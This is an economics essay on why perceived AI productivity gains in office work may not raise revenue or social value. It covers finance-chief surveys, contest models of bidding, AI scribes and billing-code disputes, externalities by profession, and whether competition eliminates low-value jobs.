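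Baslandze and colleagues also asked the firms that had invested in AI why they did. The table compares firms that rated a reason very or extremely important with those that didn't, allowing for the other reasons and for the sector. The figures are percentage points for 2025.

| Reason for investing | Difference in reported gain | Difference in implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient production | +1.1 | −0.2 |
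| Better decisions and management | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| New or better products | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Reaching or serving customers | 0.0 | +0.8 |

Some firms bought AI for better decisions and management, a category that covers data analysis, forecasting and similar work, and is the closest to the reports that sceptics complain about. These firms thought AI had made their workers more productive, but not that it had raised revenue per worker. They didn't expect it to do so in 2026 either, when the difference in implied gain was −0.3, too close to zero to count as a loss. Firms that wanted more efficient production did expect higher revenue per worker in 2026, by about a percentage point. The researchers suggest that gains from reorganising a firm take longer to appear, which may be right. The sample is only about 350 firms, and something other than their reasons for buying AI may explain the difference.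 Still, this is about the best evidence there is that the gain depends on the kind of work.

### Four explanations for the missing gain

Economists could explain the gap between perceived gains and revenue in at least four ways, and each one predicts something different.

| Explanation | What happens to the gain | Finding that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | It reaches sales or costs only after the firm reorganises | Firms that report a gain in one year have higher sales per worker a year or two later |
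| Slack | Staff keep the freed time | Output per worker is flat, and holds up when the firm shortens hours |
| Low-value extra output | It goes into work that changes nothing | The firm produces more documents, but sales and costs stay the same, and nobody complains when it stops producing the extra ones |
| Gains passed to customers | Buyers pay less or get more for the same price | Prices fall or quality improves across an industry, while sales per worker stay flat |

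Baslandze and colleagues favour delay as the explanation. In all four sectors they studied, the gain executives reported for 2025 was about the same as the implied gain they expected for 2026. On this reading, a firm whose staff become more productive one year sells more the next. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, and people who are optimistic about AI would make it whether or not sales were going to rise. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also expected much more from the next three years (1.4%) than they had seen in the last three. If the finance chiefs answer the same questions about 2026 once the year is over, an implied gain near 1.8% would be strong evidence for delay, while one still near 0.6% would count against it.

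A study of European firms gives better evidence that the gains take time. Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms from 2019 to 2024 and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. Firms that also spent more on training their staff gained more, as one would expect if people must learn to use AI before it helps. Most of that period was before ChatGPT, though, so much of the AI the firms used did not write reports. Babina and colleagues found that American firms that invested more in AI before 2018 grew faster because they launched more products, but their sales per worker did not rise.

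Slack could explain why most executives see no effect. If staff finish early and tell nobody, neither sales nor costs change. It explains the finance chiefs' answers less well, because a finance chief who doesn't know that staff are faster would have no reason to report a rise in output per worker. The direct evidence of slack is also modest. It amounted to half an hour a week in Korea, and few Danes reported it.

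The finance chiefs' answers fit better with the idea that the extra output is worth little. They would see more analysis and more presentations and count this as higher productivity, but find no matching rise in revenue. The results for decisions and management also suggest this, as do the diaries from the Department for Business and Trade. But no study here has counted a firm's documents before and after AI and then checked which ones mattered.

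Reimers and Waldfogel studied the extra output in the book market and found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Most of the decline came from an influx of new authors. Yet the books ranked in the top 1,000 of their category each month were better than before, and the researchers estimated that the benefit to readers could eventually grow by 25% to 50%. So extra output can be worth having even if it is poor on average, provided that people can ignore the bad part. This is easier for people choosing novels than for employees who receive memos from their head of department.

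The finance chiefs' answers would look much the same if customers were receiving the gain, because falling prices can hold revenue down while staff produce more. Better quality at an unchanged price has the same effect, as Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge. This should be easy to test, because the regular survey of finance chiefs that supplied most of their sample also covers how fast firms' own prices are rising. If firms with a large gap have raised prices more slowly than others in their industry, customers are probably getting part of the gain.

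All four explanations assume that productivity did rise. METR's programmers believed AI had sped them up by 20% when it had slowed them down, and some finance chiefs may be making the same mistake about their staff.

### Hard to value, hard to check

A payroll total is right or wrong, and a customer will say if their problem hasn't been solved. A market analysis is good, and valuable, if it leads to a better decision than the firm would have made without it. So a manager who can't tell what the analysis is worth usually can't tell whether it is good either, and has to judge it by its appearance. A clear, well-organised report was weak evidence that somebody had thought about the subject when it took hours to write, and it is even weaker evidence now that AI can write one in minutes.

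In the Department for Business and Trade's trial, analysts watched some staff make slides. Those with Copilot finished in under 11 minutes, compared with 18 and a half for those without it. But an analyst using a mark scheme gave the Copilot slides only 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, and gave the others 5. So few people took part that these scores are only illustrative.

A manager reviewing a finished slide deck has no answer key to check it against, and one who doesn't know the subject could easily miss the errors. Having an AI model check the slides might help, but it could make the same mistakes as the model that produced the slides.

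Even trained professionals can miss errors in fluent text. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks with or without GPT-4, then a leading model. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants who used it worked 25% faster, and graders rated their results 40% higher. On a task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without AI, apparently because they trusted a wrong answer that was confidently worded.

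Proper checking can use up the whole saving. Suppose an analyst who costs $50 an hour takes five hours to write a report, or $250. With AI the draft takes one hour, or $50, but a senior colleague who costs $100 an hour needs two hours to check it thoroughly, which brings the total back to $250. A manager who skips the check saves $200 on every report, and the saving appears in the department's accounts the same month. If the report is wrong, the cost may turn up a year later in another department, or nobody may ever trace it to the report.

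## Private benefit and social value

Even if AI raises a firm's revenue, the money may have come from a competitor. For example, some of the customers that firms in the Atlanta Fed's survey reached with AI presumably used to buy elsewhere. So even work that a firm reads in full can be worth its cost to the firm while adding no value for society.

### Knowing something first

The classic example, from Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), is an imagined community that lives on corn. Each person has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good, which has a 60% chance, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade promises of next year's corn. A promise of one unit if the harvest is good costs 0.3 of a unit of today's corn, and a promise of one if it is bad costs 0.5.

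One person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. That person's 80 bad-harvest promises are now worthless, but nobody else knows this, so they still sell for 80 × 0.5 = 40 units of today's corn. The 40 units buy 40 ÷ 0.3 = 133 good-harvest promises, so the person will have 333 units next year instead of 200, and the extra 133 will come from other people's harvests.

If everyone learns the news at once, nobody buys bad-harvest promises, the price of good-harvest promises rises to 0.5, and everyone ends up with the 200 units they would have had anyway. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for such a forecast.

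A forecast becomes useful when people can act on it. In Hirshleifer's next version, each person can give up one unit of today's corn to get 2.5 more units next year, but must choose which kind of harvest to prepare for. Without a forecast, everyone prepares for a bad harvest, because promises of corn in a bad harvest sell for more than promises of corn in a good one. If everyone learns that the harvest will be good, they prepare for that instead, and each gets 202.5 units rather than 200. Someone who learns it in secret still prepares for a bad harvest, because other people don't know that the bad-harvest promises will be worthless and pay a good price for them. That person ends up with 337.5 units, a gain of 137.5, compared with 2.5 each when everyone has the forecast.

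People may waste even more when they disagree about the outcome. Hirshleifer gave the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 would not pay the full cost alone, but several owners who are each sure their own horse will win would share it.

Some of the analysis that AI speeds up can benefit a firm much more than it benefits society. Suppose a fund's analyst uses photographs of car parks to estimate a retailer's sales two days before the retailer publishes them. The fund can make a lot of money, mostly from whoever sold it the shares too cheaply. Society gains only if somebody makes a better decision in those two days, such as a supplier who sees the share price move and changes a delivery. Hirshleifer called information like this *foreknowledge*, because everyone would have learned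 it eventually. He contrasted it with *discovery*, which is learning something nobody will know unless somebody does the work, such as whether an alloy with an extremely high melting point is possible.

His model assumes perfect markets, in which everyone already knows what everyone else is offering. In real markets, information that helps buyers find sellers has a social value that the model leaves out.

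### Two firms bidding for one contract

Firms also use bids, advertisements and lawsuits to take business from each other. A simple contest model shows how a faster tool affects this kind of work.

Two design agencies, A and B, are bidding for a contract worth $100,000 to the winner, before the cost of preparing the bid. Each agency's chance of winning equals its share of the total work on the two bids, so if A does 300 hours and B does 100, A has a three in four chance of winning. Either agency would give the client an equally good design.

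An hour costs $50. If A does *x* hours of work and B does *y*, A's expected profit, meaning its average over many such contests, is:

$100,000 × x/(x + y) − $50 × x

A keeps adding hours as long as one more hour adds more than $50 to its expected winnings, and B does the same. One more hour is worth $100,000 × y/(x + y)² to A and $100,000 × x/(x + y)² to B. Both amounts equal $50 when each agency works 500 hours, because an extra hour then raises the chance of winning by 0.05 percentage points. Neither agency can do better by changing its own hours, a situation economists call an *equilibrium*. Each agency spends $25,000 and wins half the time, so its expected profit is $50,000 − $25,000 = $25,000.

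Now AI halves A's costs, so A can do an hour's worth of work for $25. Each agency works until the value of extra work equals its cost, which gives y/x = 25/50. A therefore does twice as much work as B and wins two-thirds of the time.

| | Neither has AI | Only A has AI | Both have AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's work, in old hours | 500 | 889 | 1,000 |
| B's work, in old hours | 500 | 444 | 1,000 |
| A's chance of winning | 50% | 67% | 50% |
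| Spending by each agency | $25,000 | $22,222 | $25,000 |
| A's expected profit | $25,000 | $44,444 | $25,000 |
| B's expected profit | $25,000 | $11,111 | $25,000 |

When both agencies have the tool, each produces twice as much work for the same money and still wins half the time. Their spending doesn't fall, because an agency's chance of winning depends only on its share of the total work, and that share stays the same when both double their output.

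Each agency will still pay for the tool. Suppose it costs $10,000 per contract. If B doesn't have it, buying it is worth about $19,400 to A. If B does have it, buying it is worth about $13,900 to A, because it raises A's profit from $11,111 to $25,000. So A buys the tool whatever B does, B does the same for the same reason, and after paying for it both end up with $15,000 instead of $25,000. Each purchase is therefore evidence that the tool is worth its price to the agency buying it, but not that it is worth its price to the two agencies together.

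The client could prevent this by limiting the length of bids. If a page limit held each bid to what would take 200 hours without AI, AI would cut each agency's cost from $10,000 to $5,000 and free 100 hours for something else. Without a limit, AI could increase total spending by attracting more bidders. In this model, five agencies with equal costs would spend $16,000 each, or $80,000 in total, compared with $50,000 for two. Job applicants compete for a vacancy in much the same way.

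The result changes if the work also improves the product. Suppose the agencies plan the design while they prepare their bids, and the client values each hour's worth of work in the winning bid at $40. (The loser's work is wasted.) Without AI, the client gains 500 × $40 = $20,000. When both agencies have AI, the client gains 1,000 × $40 = $40,000. The agencies' spending and profits are the same as before, so the tool creates $20,000 of social value, all of which goes to the client.

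The extra work may be worth less than the original work. If it is mostly decoration worth $4 an hour, the client gains only $2,000. If the client's staff also spend 50 more hours reading the longer bids, at $50 an hour, that costs $2,500, and the tool does slightly more harm than good. The sceptics' point about marginal value applies here too, but the benefit that matters is the client's, which neither agency's accounts would show.

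### AI note-taking and medical bills

AI note-taking in American medicine saves time and changes who pays whom. *Ambient scribes* are programs that listen to a patient's visit and draft the doctor's notes. Some also suggest billing codes.

The time saving seems real. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* cites a study of 263 clinicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. The clinicians also reported less after-hours paperwork and more attention to patients. Comparing the same people before and after can exaggerate the benefit, because they may simply like a new tool, but less typing in the evening helps clinicians without making anyone else worse off.

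The tools can also raise revenue. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one health system took in $1,004 more a month per clinician. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, said a scribe costs $300 to $500 per user per month.

Suppose a scribe costs $400 a month and saves a doctor ten hours of evening typing, which the doctor would pay $60 an hour to avoid. Suppose also that the whole $1,004 comes from higher charges for the same visits.

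| | Gain or loss per month |
|---|---|
| Hospital ($1,004 − $400) | +$604 |
| Doctor (10 × $60) | +$600 |
| Insurers and patients | −$1,004 |
| Everyone together | +$200 |

Society gains $200 because the doctor's saved time is worth more than the scribe costs. If the scribe saved no time, the hospital would still gain $604 and still buy it, but society would lose $400. These figures would change if some of the extra revenue came from additional visits, because those patients would get care for the money. Neprash thinks hospitals may press doctors to see more patients to recover the cost of the scribes.

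### Are the higher bills correct?

American insurers pay for an office visit according to a code for its complexity. Trilliant Health studied six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. At one system, the share for new patients rose from 60.5% to 80.0%.

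The study is weak evidence about AI. It had no comparison group, and hospitals adopted scribes mainly in the last few years of the period. The coding rules also changed in 2021, giving more weight to the doctor's decisions or the length of the visit and less to the record of the examination. In an earlier study of physicians' offices generally, Trilliant Health found that the second-highest code for existing patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits between 2018 and 2023.

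Hospitals usually get a fixed payment for an inpatient that depends on the patient's diagnoses, and recording an additional diagnosis can move the patient into a group with a higher payment. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) describes an analysis by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, of claims from the second quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2025. In a tenth of the hospitals, the share of admissions coded as complex rose by 13.1 points to 59.8%, while in the rest it rose by 4.2 points. The association estimated that AI-enabled coding had added $663 million to inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion to outpatient spending.

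Much of the argument is about anaemia after childbirth. The hospitals with fast-rising codes went from recording it in 4% of maternity admissions to 12.3%, but gave hardly any more blood transfusions. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for hospital finance managers, replied that doctors treat many such patients with iron or observation alone, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. He thought AI was helping hospitals record conditions they had previously missed.

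The figures partly support him. At the start, the other hospitals recorded the condition in 7.9% of admissions, about twice the rate of the fast-rising group, so that group may well have been recording too few cases. But catching up explains a rise only to about 8%, not to 12.3%, unless the other hospitals, which ended at 8.2%, were missing cases too. The most damaging evidence against the hospitals is an audit described by Fortune (2026), which found that fewer than 20% of the recorded cases at the hospital system with the steepest rise met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. That is only one system, though, and the most extreme one.

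In September 2026 the association estimated $942 million in added costs for its member insurers between 2023 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) reports that about 70% of this came from additional diagnoses, some of which AI tools can find from a single laboratory result. This estimate overlaps with the earlier one, so the two can't be added together. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, told reporters that some of the increase might be correct coding but that inflated coding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

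Hospitals were also raising their billing codes before AI scribes were common. Trilliant Health cites an estimate that inflated inpatient coding brought hospitals an extra $14.6 billion in 2019. So AI probably added to an existing contest over billing, and a rise in codes after 2022 cannot all be due to AI.

Everyone in this dispute has a financial interest in the answer:

| Party | Position | Interest |
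|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross Blue Shield Association | Hospitals bill for sicker patients without giving more care | Its members pay the bills |
| American Hospital Association | The accusations are unsubstantiated | Its members send the bills |
| Makers of AI billing tools | The tools correct years of incomplete records | They sell the tools, and extra revenue is a reason to buy |
| Trilliant Health | Fuller notes are a likelier cause than fraud | It advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers |

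LaPointe (2026) reports the tool makers' position in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. Neprash, whose research received a grant from the NIHCM Foundation, told a conference that the truth was probably somewhere in between.

To measure how much scribes raise bills, a hospital group could give scribes to randomly chosen doctors first and compare those doctors' codes, visits and working hours with those of doctors still waiting. To check whether the higher bills are correct, independent doctors could code a sample of visits from recordings, without seeing the bills. If their codes matched the bills sent with AI and were higher than those sent without it, the hospitals would be right about past under-billing. If their codes matched the older, lower bills, the insurers would be right. Trilliant Health points out that the scribes create the records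 such an audit needs.

Even if the hospitals are right, most of the extra payment is a transfer. A patient who had anaemia all along is no healthier because the bill now mentions it. Accurate records have some social value, since a later doctor may use them and researchers can compare hospitals more fairly. Fair payment might also make hospitals more willing to take complicated patients. But these benefits depend little on whether the bill went up by $10 or $40, the range of price differences between codes that Trilliant Health gives as an example.

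### The insurers respond

Some insurers have responded by *down-coding* claims, paying for a less complex visit than the one the hospital billed. Neprash calls this the "AI coding wars". In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association complains that insurers use the idea of widespread inflated coding as a pretext for cutting payments, forcing hospitals into burdensome appeals to get their money. Hospitals believe the insurers are ahead, according to Emerson's *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (2026), but the $942 million estimate suggests otherwise.

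As with the two design agencies, a hospital that buys better software gains only until insurers buy better software to check its claims. If both then spend more on claims, reviews and appeals, payments may end up near where they began, with the extra spending wasted. In the earlier example, the scribe produced a net gain of $200 a month per doctor. If the hospital and the insurers each spent another $100 a month arguing over that doctor's bills, that would cancel the gain.

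The American Hospital Association says the health system spends over $1 trillion a year on administration and hopes AI will reduce that spending. AI probably will for tasks with a clear end, such as writing up a patient's visit. Savings are less likely in payment disputes, because when one side does more, so does the other. Insurers can also pass higher costs on, and Neprash warns that consumers and taxpayers may end up paying for inflated coding if insurers don't fight it.

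### Externalities by profession

An *externality* is a gain or loss that falls on someone who is not party to a transaction. The anaemia codes and the agencies' bids each concern one kind of work, but some economists have tried to estimate externalities for whole professions. In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015) used such estimates to work out how income tax should steer talented people between careers. They took the estimates from earlier research and compared them with each profession's share of US income in 2005.

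| Profession | Externality, as a share of all US income | Externality per dollar earned | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | +16.7% | +$9.28 | What people would pay for the longer lives that medical research made possible |
| Teaching | +7.3% | +$2.28 | Pupils' higher earnings, minus teachers' pay |
| Engineering | +0.6% | +$0.15 | Comparison of countries with more and fewer engineering students |
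| Law | −0.2% | −$0.10 | The same comparison for law students |
| Finance | −1.4% | −$0.33 | Extra fees that investors pay to try to beat the market |
| Management | 0 | 0 | A model in which chief executives' pay reflects their skill and their firm |
| Consulting and IT | 0 | 0 | An experiment that measured how consultants affected factories |
| Sales, medicine, property, the arts | 0 | 0 | No usable estimate |

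The reasoning behind the finance figure is close to Hirshleifer's argument. Investors who pay a manager to pick winning shares are paying to know something before other investors do. Lockwood and colleagues counted all the extra fees as a loss because other researchers had found that share and bond prices predicted company earnings no better than in 1960, despite the finance industry's huge growth.

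Lockwood and colleagues call the estimates "highly uncertain". Their 16.7% figure for research covers only medical research and is based on the value people place on living longer. Two other methods gave 5.4% and 2.7%. For management, they used zero but also tested −7.7%, from a study that attributed much of chief executives' pay to bargaining over money that would otherwise go to shareholders. That would be a loss of about 60 cents for every dollar managers earn. For law and engineering, they had only a comparison between countries, which could differ in many other ways.

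The table's zeros are its weakest part for judging office work. The zero for consulting rests on an experiment, but the zero for sales means only that nobody had measured the effect. Lockwood and colleagues note that in theory advertising could do good or harm. Because they assumed zero unless there was a clear finding, the table does not show that most office work is harmless, or that it is worthless.

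The table is also not a reliable guide to the value of the next hour of work, because Lockwood and colleagues calculated averages by dividing each profession's total externality by its total income. Still, the averages show how far wages can differ from social value. Suppose AI raised the output of finance and research by 10% each, and the extra output was as valuable as the rest. Finance earned 4.3% of all income and research 1.8%, so the gains measured by wages would be worth 0.43% of income for finance and 0.18% for research. Adding the externalities changes these figures to 0.29% for finance and 1.85% for research. Even with the lowest estimate for research, the research figure would be 0.45%.

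### New tasks that do harm

The forecasts based on Hulten's theorem count only tasks that people already do. AI also makes new tasks possible, and some of them, such as Acemoglu's example of online manipulation, can earn money and raise GDP while making people worse off.

Acemoglu used research on the harm done by social media to estimate roughly how AI could raise GDP while lowering welfare. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, reports his estimate as a 2% rise in GDP and a 0.72% fall in welfare, or a net loss of 36 cents for each dollar of revenue. The welfare loss is about as large as the entire 0.66% gain he forecasts from AI.

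The essay objects that Acemoglu gave no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or to expect harmful new tasks to outweigh useful ones. The objection is fair, and Acemoglu's figure is better read as an example of how to count such tasks than as a forecast. But his basic point doesn't depend on the figure. Suppose AI makes convincing scam emails easy to write, and a household starts paying $10 a month for a filter to block them. The filter's sales count as output, but the household is at best as well off as it was before the scams.

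### Work worth more to society than to the employer

Research has long been the standard example of work that firms do too little of. Once a firm's research shows how to make a better battery, others can use the knowledge at almost no cost, and the firm can charge only some of them. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794, then spent years and a good deal of money trying to make people pay for using it, mostly without success. Cotton growing still expanded enormously, and Hirshleifer thought it would have expanded much less if Whitney had got the terms he wanted.

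Hirshleifer pointed out that an inventor also knows before anyone else how the invention will change prices, and could profit from that. Whitney, for example, could have bought land suited to cotton before his cotton gin raised its price. These gains come at other people's expense, so an inventor could in principle earn more than the invention is worth to society. Hirshleifer concluded that theory alone can't settle whether inventors are paid too much or too little. Research can also be partly a contest. If two companies race to patent the same drug and one wins by a month, much of the money spent on getting there first only gets the drug to patients a month sooner.

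The estimates collected by Lockwood and colleagues suggest that research is underpaid overall. They calculated that a subsidy for research would do over 40 times as much good as the best income tax they could design. If that is even roughly right, a forecast that values a scientist's saved hours at their wage could miss most of the benefit of a tool that helps them find a treatment sooner. GDP also doesn't count the value of living longer.

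Teaching can also be worth more to society than to the school that pays for it. Lockwood and colleagues assumed that an extra year of schooling raises earnings by 10.5%, while teachers earned 3.2% of all income. On those figures, a dollar spent on teachers' pay produces about $3.28 in pupils' earnings. Suppose AI marks homework well enough to free two hours a week for a teacher who earns $50 an hour. Over a 40-week school year, the school pays $4,000 for those 80 hours. If the teacher spent them on teaching as useful as the average hour, pupils would eventually earn about $13,100 more. The school's accounts would show no gain, because the school receives none of those earnings.

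That estimate is probably too high. Extra hours may help less than the hours pupils already get. Employers may also pay educated workers more partly because a certificate sets them apart from other applicants. In that case, some of a pupil's higher pay is another applicant's loss, and the 10.5% overstates what schooling adds to the economy.

People can benefit from a product without anyone paying for it. Suppose a volunteer uses AI to write a free program for filling in a tax form, and 10,000 people each save an hour that they value at $20. The program is worth $200,000 a year to them, but it has no sales. If it replaces a $15 program that those people used to buy, recorded sales fall by $150,000. An economist could estimate the benefit by asking users how much they would have to be paid to give up the program for a year. The offer should preferably involve a real payment, since people may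 name any figure when no money is at stake.

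## Whether competition removes jobs of little value

The usual reply to the claim that much office work is worthless is that no firm would keep paying for it. Suppose two furniture makers each sell 10,000 tables a year at $500, for sales of $5 million. The first spends $4.6 million a year, and the second spends $4.9 million because it also pays five people $60,000 each to write reports that nobody reads. If the first cuts its price to $480 and the second has to match it, the first still makes $200,000 a year while the second loses $100,000. The second then has to drop the reports or eventually close, and the five jobs disappear either way. Economists call this process *market selection*.

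### The argument and its premises

Alchian's version of the argument, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), does not require managers to know what they are doing, because profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be travelling. Milton Friedman made the idea famous three years later, arguing that economists can treat firms as if they maximised their returns, because firms that behaved very differently would be unlikely to stay in business for long.

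In the same way, the owner of the furniture maker doesn't need to know that the reports are pointless, as long as some rival happens not to write them. Applied to office jobs, the argument has four premises:

1. The firm has rivals that could take its customers by charging less.
2. The people who decide on staffing lose money if they keep useless staff, or lose out to firms whose managers don't.
3. Rivals are free to do without the work.
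4. Firms can find out which work costs more than it brings in, or at least some firms drop it by chance.

If all four hold, work that costs a firm more than it brings in should gradually disappear. Each of them fails in some offices.

A government office has no rivals to push it to cut waste, and a firm without close rivals can afford waste as long as its profits cover it. A supermarket chain with sales of $100 million and a 3% profit margin makes $3 million, so 30 pointless jobs at $100,000 each would use up all of its profit. A software company with the same sales and a 30% margin could pay for 150 such jobs and still make $15 million. Alchian stressed that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, and that it competes with its actual rivals, who may be no better. He wrote that the prize in a race goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". If every insurer holds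 the same useless Monday meeting, none loses customers because of it.

Competition limits how much waste there can be. If 37% of a firm's staff were useless, as Graeber took YouGov's poll to imply, a rival without them would pay 37% less in wages. Where wages make up half of all costs, the rival's total costs would be 18.5% lower, and few firms could survive that disadvantage for long. If 5% of the staff were useless, the rival's costs would be only 2.5% lower, which a better location or a well-known brand could easily outweigh. So competition is a good reason to doubt the 37% figure, at least in private firms with many rivals, but hardly any reason to doubt the 5% figure.

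Managers may also gain status from staff they don't pay for, like the department head whose four extra people cost the shareholders $160,000 a year. Alchian could reply that the manager's motives don't matter, because firms with such managers lose business to firms without them. But most large firms have department heads with similar motives, so there may be no leaner rival. A buyer could take over the company and cut the four jobs, but if the company makes $10 million a year, that would raise its profit by only about 1.6%, too little to justify a takeover. If managers' desire for status does keep pointless jobs in place, such jobs should be rarer in small firms whose owners pay the wages themselves.

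Rules can make every firm do the same work. If the law requires 20 banks to file a report that costs each $2 million a year, no bank can undercut the others by not filing it, and customers probably pay most of the $40 million. Competition rewards the bank that files the report most cheaply, but it doesn't show whether the regulator needs the report. Some required work is valuable. Firms would probably do too few fire inspections if the law didn't require them, since a fire also harms the neighbours.

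Customers can also require pointless work. Competing subcontractors could have offered to move the German soldier's computer for less than Kurt's employer did, but the winner would still have had to make the trip.

Finally, managers often can't tell what a job contributes. Alchian doubted that firms can generally find the best way of working by trial and error. The method works only if managers can tell whether each trial has succeeded, and if each small improvement leads towards the best arrangement overall. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without being able to reach the top of the mound. A harmful change can also look like a success at first. A bank that stops keeping investment records looks better off every month until a customer sues.

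Managers who can't measure what works tend to copy firms that have done well. Alchian's examples of what they copy were conventional accounting ratios and "proper" advertising policy. But copying spreads whatever successful firms have in common, useful or not. If a leading consultancy produces a 60-page slide deck for every client, smaller rivals may copy the deck along with the advice. Every firm may eventually produce one, and then competition can't show whether anyone needs it.

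### Firms survive on profit

Competition acts on a firm's total profit, so a popular product can pay for pointless jobs for many years. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) found that both efficiency and strong demand helped producers survive. The paper examined industries with separate data on each producer's prices and quantities, whereas most earlier research had only sales figures and so measured revenue productivity rather than the quantity each producer made. Producers with high revenue productivity tended to charge high prices, while those that made more goods from the same inputs tended to charge low ones. Earlier studies understated the effects of both efficiency and demand because they did not separate the two.

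For example, one workshop might make 1,000 chairs a year per worker and sell them for $90 each, while another makes 800 and sells them for $125. Each worker brings in $90,000 at the first workshop and $100,000 at the second. If each worker's wages and materials cost $95,000 a year, the workshop that makes more chairs per worker closes and the other survives.

The higher price might mean the chairs are more comfortable, in which case the customers benefit too. It might also mean that there is no other furniture shop nearby, or that the workshop has spent heavily on advertising to draw customers away from its rival. The accounts look the same in each case. So even where all four premises hold, market selection favours work that benefits the firm, whether or not it has any social value. A design agency that wins contracts with elaborate bids will outlast one that submits simpler bids, even if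 both would have done the job equally well.

### Three jobs when the cost falls by two-thirds

How AI affects a job depends partly on who benefits from the work. Three hypothetical teams each have three people, and each person costs $90,000 a year. One team writes internal reports that nobody reads. Another writes bids to win contracts over an equally good rival. The third prepares tax returns for customers who need them. A free AI tool lets one person do the work of three, so each team can produce the same output for $90,000 instead of $270,000.

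| | Unread reports | Bids against a rival | Tax returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps one person and the same output | It saves $180,000 and still wastes $90,000 | It saves $180,000 but wins less often, unless the rival also holds back | It saves $180,000, most of which goes to customers if rivals cut their prices |
| The firm keeps three people and triples the output | It wastes $270,000 as before, plus any time spent reading | It wins as often as before if the rival does the same | It gains only if customers want more returns |
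| The firm drops the work | It saves everything the work costs | It loses the contracts | It loses the customers |

The firm would do best to stop writing the unread reports, but AI makes that less urgent. If it took $50,000 of staff time to find out which reports anyone reads, stopping the unread ones would have recovered that in about two months before AI, when it would have saved $270,000 a year. With AI, it would save only $90,000 a year, so recovering the $50,000 would take nearly seven months. The bank's incentive to cut unread reports weakened in the same way when the cost of its reporting department fell from $30 million to $10 million.

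Automation can also expose pointless work. Before a firm can hand a report over to AI, somebody has to specify what goes into it, who receives it and how they use it, and may find that they don't use it. This probably depends on who automates the work. An analyst who quietly uses a chatbot has good reason not to ask whether anyone needs the report, while a project team with a savings target might ask at once. AI hardly lowers the cost of some pointless jobs, such as that of an assistant employed only to make a manager look important, because software is a poor substitute for a person in that role.

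Competition keeps the bid writers employed. A firm that dismissed them would save their wages but lose its contracts, so neither firm can do so alone. As in the contest between the two design agencies, each firm is likely to keep its three writers and produce three times as much. If the client limits the length of bids, one writer at each firm is enough, and the other four can do something else.

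How many jobs the tax team keeps depends on demand. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, note that higher productivity can either raise or reduce employment in an occupation, depending partly on how strongly demand responds. If competition cuts the price of a return by two-thirds, the team keeps all three jobs only if customers buy three times as many. Few people need a second tax return, so two of the three jobs would probably go. Legal advice might be different, because many people who can't afford it now would buy it at a third of the price. If customers bought five times as much advice, a team of three would grow to five.

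The firm could therefore cut two useful tax jobs while it keeps all three people who write unread reports.

### What has happened to office jobs so far

Finance chiefs expect AI to change the mix of jobs more than the total. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, they expected the share of their staff in routine clerical work to fall by 0.76 percentage points in 2026 and by 2.19 points by 2028, compared with 2025. They expected the share in skilled technical jobs, such as engineering and data analysis, to rise by 1.35 points by 2028. In a firm that keeps 1,000 employees, that would mean about 22 fewer clerical jobs and 14 more technical ones.

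Half of the firms said AI would not replace any roles. Large firms expected to cut jobs, while small firms expected to add a few. Weighted to represent the whole economy, their answers implied a loss of about 502,000 American jobs in 2026, or just under 0.4% of the total. The margin of error runs from 78,000 to 925,000 jobs.

The researchers also counted how often firms described AI as replacing people in an occupation and how often they described it as helping them. For office and administrative support, firms mentioned replacement twice as often as help. For management, they mentioned help about seven times as often as replacement. Finance chiefs are managers themselves, so they may be inclined to think managers are hard to replace. But the pattern also fits the difference between work that is easy to check, such as bookkeeping, and work that isn't, such as a manager's plans.

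Payroll records are more direct evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

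Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap for young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. The researchers suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, checkable tasks that used to justify hiring beginners.

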